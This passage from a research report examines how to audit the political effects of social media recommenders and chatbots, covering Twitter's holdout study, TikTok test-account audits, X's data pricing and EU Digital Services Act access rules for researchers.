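| Everyone compared with nobody | 100% | 0% | 6.0 points |

The individual holdout misses the whole effect of friends, while the clusters capture most of it.

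Randomising whole clusters makes the estimate less precise, because people in a cluster resemble each other and each additional member adds less information. The variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each cluster and *ρ* is the share of the variation in attitudes that lies between clusters. With 20,000 people in 200 clusters of 100, and *ρ* at 0.05, the factor is 5.95. The experiment is then about as precise as one that randomises 3,400 individuals, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations.

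Connected users often share a party, so researchers should pair clusters with similar politics and activity, then hold out one of each pair at random. This still can't isolate the influence of national politicians and journalists, because they have followers in every cluster. An audit might reasonably use both designs, randomising individuals to get a precise estimate and clusters to check how much that estimate leaves out.

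### Twitter's holdout

When Twitter introduced its recommender in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological feed as a holdout group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared this group with a sample of 4% of the other users. By then, the holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts, none of which had ever had the recommender. Most of the researchers were from Twitter.

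They measured amplification, meaning how much further a set of tweets travelled with the recommender:

amplification = (share of recommender group reached / share of holdout reached) − 1

A tweet counted as reaching someone if at least half of it was on screen for half a second. If a party's tweets reached 8% of the recommender group and 3% of the holdout, their amplification would be 8/3 − 1, or 167%.

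That was the figure for Canada's Conservatives, compared with 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six countries the recommender amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one, while in Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate ones.

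For individual politicians, however, amplification had no detectable relation to party. Both findings can be true because politicians share audiences. Suppose two politicians from the same party reach the same 10 people without the recommender, and each reaches 20 people with it. Each has an amplification of 100%. If they both reach the same 20 people, the party's amplification is also 100%. If they reach two separate groups of 20, the party's audience grows from 10 people to 40, an amplification of 300%.

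The researchers also studied about 100 million tweets with links to American news. When they classified outlets by AllSides ratings, the recommender amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and right-leaning outlets marginally more than left-leaning ones. When they used ratings from another company, Ad Fontes, the recommender amplified left-leaning outlets clearly less than any other category. The result depended partly on whose ratings they used, even with two million people in the holdout.

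Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that the holdout group saw posts shared by people who had the recommender, and think this probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve the recommender, so it kept changing during the test.

The study did not measure anyone's opinions or compare whom the groups retweeted. It also doesn't show which party's supporters saw the extra tweets. Doubling a party's reach makes feeds more one-sided if its own supporters see the extra tweets, and more mixed if its opponents do. Twitter could have investigated these questions with the same holdout. A survey of several thousand people in each group, four years after the random assignment, would have been unusually good evidence about a recommender's long-term effect on attitudes.

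### What outsiders can do without the platform

Outsiders have three main ways to find out what a feed contains.

| Method | What it records | Can it measure real opinions? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Posts on a volunteer's screen | Yes, with a survey | Few people install it, and it usually misses phone apps |
| Donated data | Whatever the company includes in a user's data file | Yes, with a survey | The file may leave out what the user was shown |
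| Test accounts | Everything the platform shows a simulated user | No | The behaviour is artificial |

Browser extensions come closest to the full design, because they can change the feed as well as record it. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. used them to randomly assign real people to different feeds. A simpler use is to compare a platform's own settings. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Duskin et al., 2024), a three-week study, found that Twitter's recommender showed participants less news than the chronological feed, but the news came from less extreme and slightly more trustworthy sources.

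Volunteers can download their own records from a platform and donate them to researchers. These records can cover years of activity, including activity on phones, and the platform only has to provide the download. But if a file lists only what someone posted and liked, it omits the posts they scrolled past, as public sharing data does. Donated data also can't create a holdout group, because everyone in the data used whatever feed they had at the time.

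Researchers have the most control with test accounts because they can create two that differ only in their politics, which nobody can do with people. Test accounts have no attitudes to change, though, so researchers can use them to measure how a recommender responds to a certain kind of behaviour but not how it affects its users.

### Test accounts on TikTok

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether TikTok moves users towards divisive topics or towards one side of them. It used 68 accounts created for the study that appeared to be in the United States. Each had an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or flat-earth theory, and all but four took a side on their topic.

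To establish an account's interests, software searched for suitable videos, watched 25 of them in full, and liked and bookmarked each one. After a day's wait, the account spent about an hour a day on TikTok's recommended feed, for 15 days in most cases. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decided whether the account should watch or skip each video, based on its description and audio transcript. On a hand-labelled test set, the model identified the topic correctly at least 95% of the time and the side at least 90%.

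One group of 32 accounts started with an interest in cooking as well as a divisive topic. Cooking videos soon took over their feeds, with almost no videos on the divisive topics except a few about politics. Another 32 started with only the divisive topic but watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over the 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received very different numbers of videos about it:

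| Topic | Videos about the topic |
|---|---|
| US politics | 5,117 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Climate change | 6 |

TikTok therefore moved these accounts away from three of the topics but kept showing them political content. Pecher and colleagues say popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics were similarly popular.

The political accounts, both left and right, mostly saw videos from their own side, and the balance did not drift over time. The last four accounts, which ran for nine days in January 2026, watched both sides equally. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning), the political videos they were shown started at about −0.7 and ended at about −0.8. If the scale is the right's share minus the left's, about 85% of those videos were left-leaning at first and about 90% by the end.

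This contrasts with earlier audits that found TikTok favouring the right. The researchers note that the news in January 2026 could explain the difference, and four accounts are too few to establish a general lean. The result is highly statistically significant, but the test seems to compare many short periods from the same four accounts, which were all exposed to the same news.

The audit is good evidence that TikTok gives a committed partisan a one-sided feed, but weaker evidence about polarisation. The accounts liked and bookmarked every video that matched their politics and skipped the rest, which few people do, and the audit had no chronological feed for comparison. The accounts also never shared anything, so we can't tell from the audit whether a one-sided feed would appear in sharing data.

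### A version for chatbots

A chatbot audit could randomise either access or settings. To test access, researchers could offer a free subscription to half of a group of people who don't use a chatbot. But some people will ignore the offer, and some who don't get it will start using a chatbot anyway. If the offer raises the proportion of users by 30 percentage points, and using a chatbot changes attitudes by 0.05 standard deviations, the two groups will differ by only 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 standard deviations. Detecting that difference would take about 70,000 people in each group.

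Randomising a setting among existing users avoids much of this dilution. The Princeton field audit switched ChatGPT's memory on and off for a few questions. A longer version could assign each person to one setting for six months and survey them before and after. It would measure the effect of personalisation, not of chatbots in general. A company could run this test on a much larger scale by withholding a new memory feature from a random 1% of users.

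Participants would also need to donate their chatbot transcripts. Without them, researchers who found no effect couldn't tell whether the chatbot was unpersuasive or nobody had asked it about politics. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, many people never discussed politics with the chatbot. Transcripts would also show which news sites the chatbot recommended to each side. But people who know researchers will read their conversations may avoid discussing politics, and those with the most to hide may refuse to take part.

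Researchers could then ask participants for their social media account names and compare the links they post over the following months. This would connect private conversations to public sharing, which outside observers cannot do. Most people post so rarely that survey responses would have to remain the main outcome.

### Buying data from X

Researchers once had generous access to Twitter's data. *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access* (Golland, Watteler and colleagues, 2026) traces how the company's policies changed. Until 2026, developers paid X a flat rate of $200 or $5,000. X now charges them for what they use, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026).

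In a price list from July 2026, X charged $0.005 to read a post and $0.01 to look up a user or each account they follow. By late November, X limited these plans to 3 million posts a month, and larger volumes required an enterprise contract. At these prices, collecting the 543 million retweets and quote tweets that Li and colleagues analysed would cost about $2.7 million and take 15 years under the monthly limit.

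A modest audit is affordable. Sampling 100,000 political retweets a week for 24 weeks would cost about $12,000 if each counts as one post. A larger sample would help little because it wouldn't remove the noise from the news. The main problem is getting users' recommended feeds, which more spending on this interface wouldn't solve. Duskin and colleagues note that Twitter's interface had never provided these feeds, so their team had to use test accounts.

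Scraping, or collecting posts automatically from X's website, carries legal risk. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in X's terms of January 2026 that sets damages of $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day, three times what X charges for that many posts. When X announced the clause, the Knight Institute (2024), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, warned that the new terms would stifle independent research.

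Bluesky is much more open. Anyone can read its public stream of posts, reposts, likes and follows for free, and outside developers can build feeds for its users. A researcher who runs such a feed knows what it sent to each person and can randomly assign people to different versions, as Brady and colleagues did. The public stream alone doesn't show what people saw, and Bluesky's left-leaning audience limits what researchers can learn there about polarisation between parties.

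### What European law gives researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two kinds of access to data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(12) gives academics and researchers at nonprofit organisations access to data that anyone can see on the service. Article 40(4) lets researchers who have passed an official vetting process request data that isn't public.

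Article 40(4) is more useful for auditing exposure, because a request could cover records of what people were shown and perhaps the results of experiments the company has already run. It does not oblige a company to run new experiments. This access is also very new. The European Commission published the detailed rules in July 2025, according to its *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025). In May 2026 it was still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to its *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

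Both kinds of access are for research on risks within the EU, so they may not help with a study of American politics. Pecher and colleagues cite Article 40(12) as permission to break TikTok's ban on automated accounts, but that argument seems weaker for accounts that pretended to be in the United States.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million under Article 40 for failures over researchers' access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* lists X's failures, which included defining eligible researchers too narrowly, setting low limits on data and banning scraping.

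According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X agreed in July to give eligible researchers public data free of charge, process applications faster and change its terms so that they no longer prohibit these researchers from scraping. It has six months to do so, until mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission considered the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

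Even free access may be incomplete. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe an audit of the research tools that Meta and TikTok already provide in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed during the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, then looked for the same posts in the tools.

Meta's tool left out 49.35% of the Instagram posts because their authors had too few followers. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the website sends with a video. Many of the missing pieces concerned TikTok's own decisions, such as whether it had demoted a post.

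These gaps could distort a measure of polarisation. If deleted posts are more hostile than others, a researcher who collects the data a month later will see less hostility than users did. X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and Bekavac and Palmieri point out that it could still block scraping by technical means. They want auditors to compare the data X's tools supply with what its users see, which would reveal such gaps.

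ChatGPT now falls under the same rules. The European Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that the chatbot counts as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, which include assessing risks to elections.

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), the designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Many conversations involve no web search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could still count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess.

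Access to public data will help little here, because ChatGPT's conversations are private. Vetted researchers might be able to request figures on which news sites ChatGPT cites, or how its answers differ when memory is on. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

### Where retweets and links remain useful

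Auditors can use retweets and shared links as an inexpensive warning system. They could follow the same accounts every week and calculate how often they retweet the other party and how far their news sources diverge. A sudden change would be a reason to save volunteers' feeds, check other platforms and ask the company what it had changed. Auditors would have to recruit the volunteers beforehand, because they can't record past feeds.

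The alarm should be sensitive, since a false alarm only leads to some extra checking. But a feed could change people's attitudes without setting it off. Several of the feeds that changed attitudes in experiments would probably have left sharing almost unchanged.

The same measures have more statistical power in an experiment, because both groups live through the same news. Detecting a fall of 0.4 percentage points in cross-party retweets would have required 221 weeks of public data before and after the change. An experiment could detect the same fall with about 39,000 active retweeters in each group, if the cross-party share varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 points. Twitter's holdout was probably large enough.

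Sharing data also cover participants who stop answering surveys, so researchers can check whether those people behaved differently from the rest. An experiment that measures both sharing and attitudes would show how closely the two are related. If experiments repeatedly found that a feed that reduced cross-party retweets also made people colder towards the other party, auditors would have some basis for interpreting a similar fall in cross-party retweets in public data. They would need to repeat the test for different kinds of feed, since the relation may differ between them.
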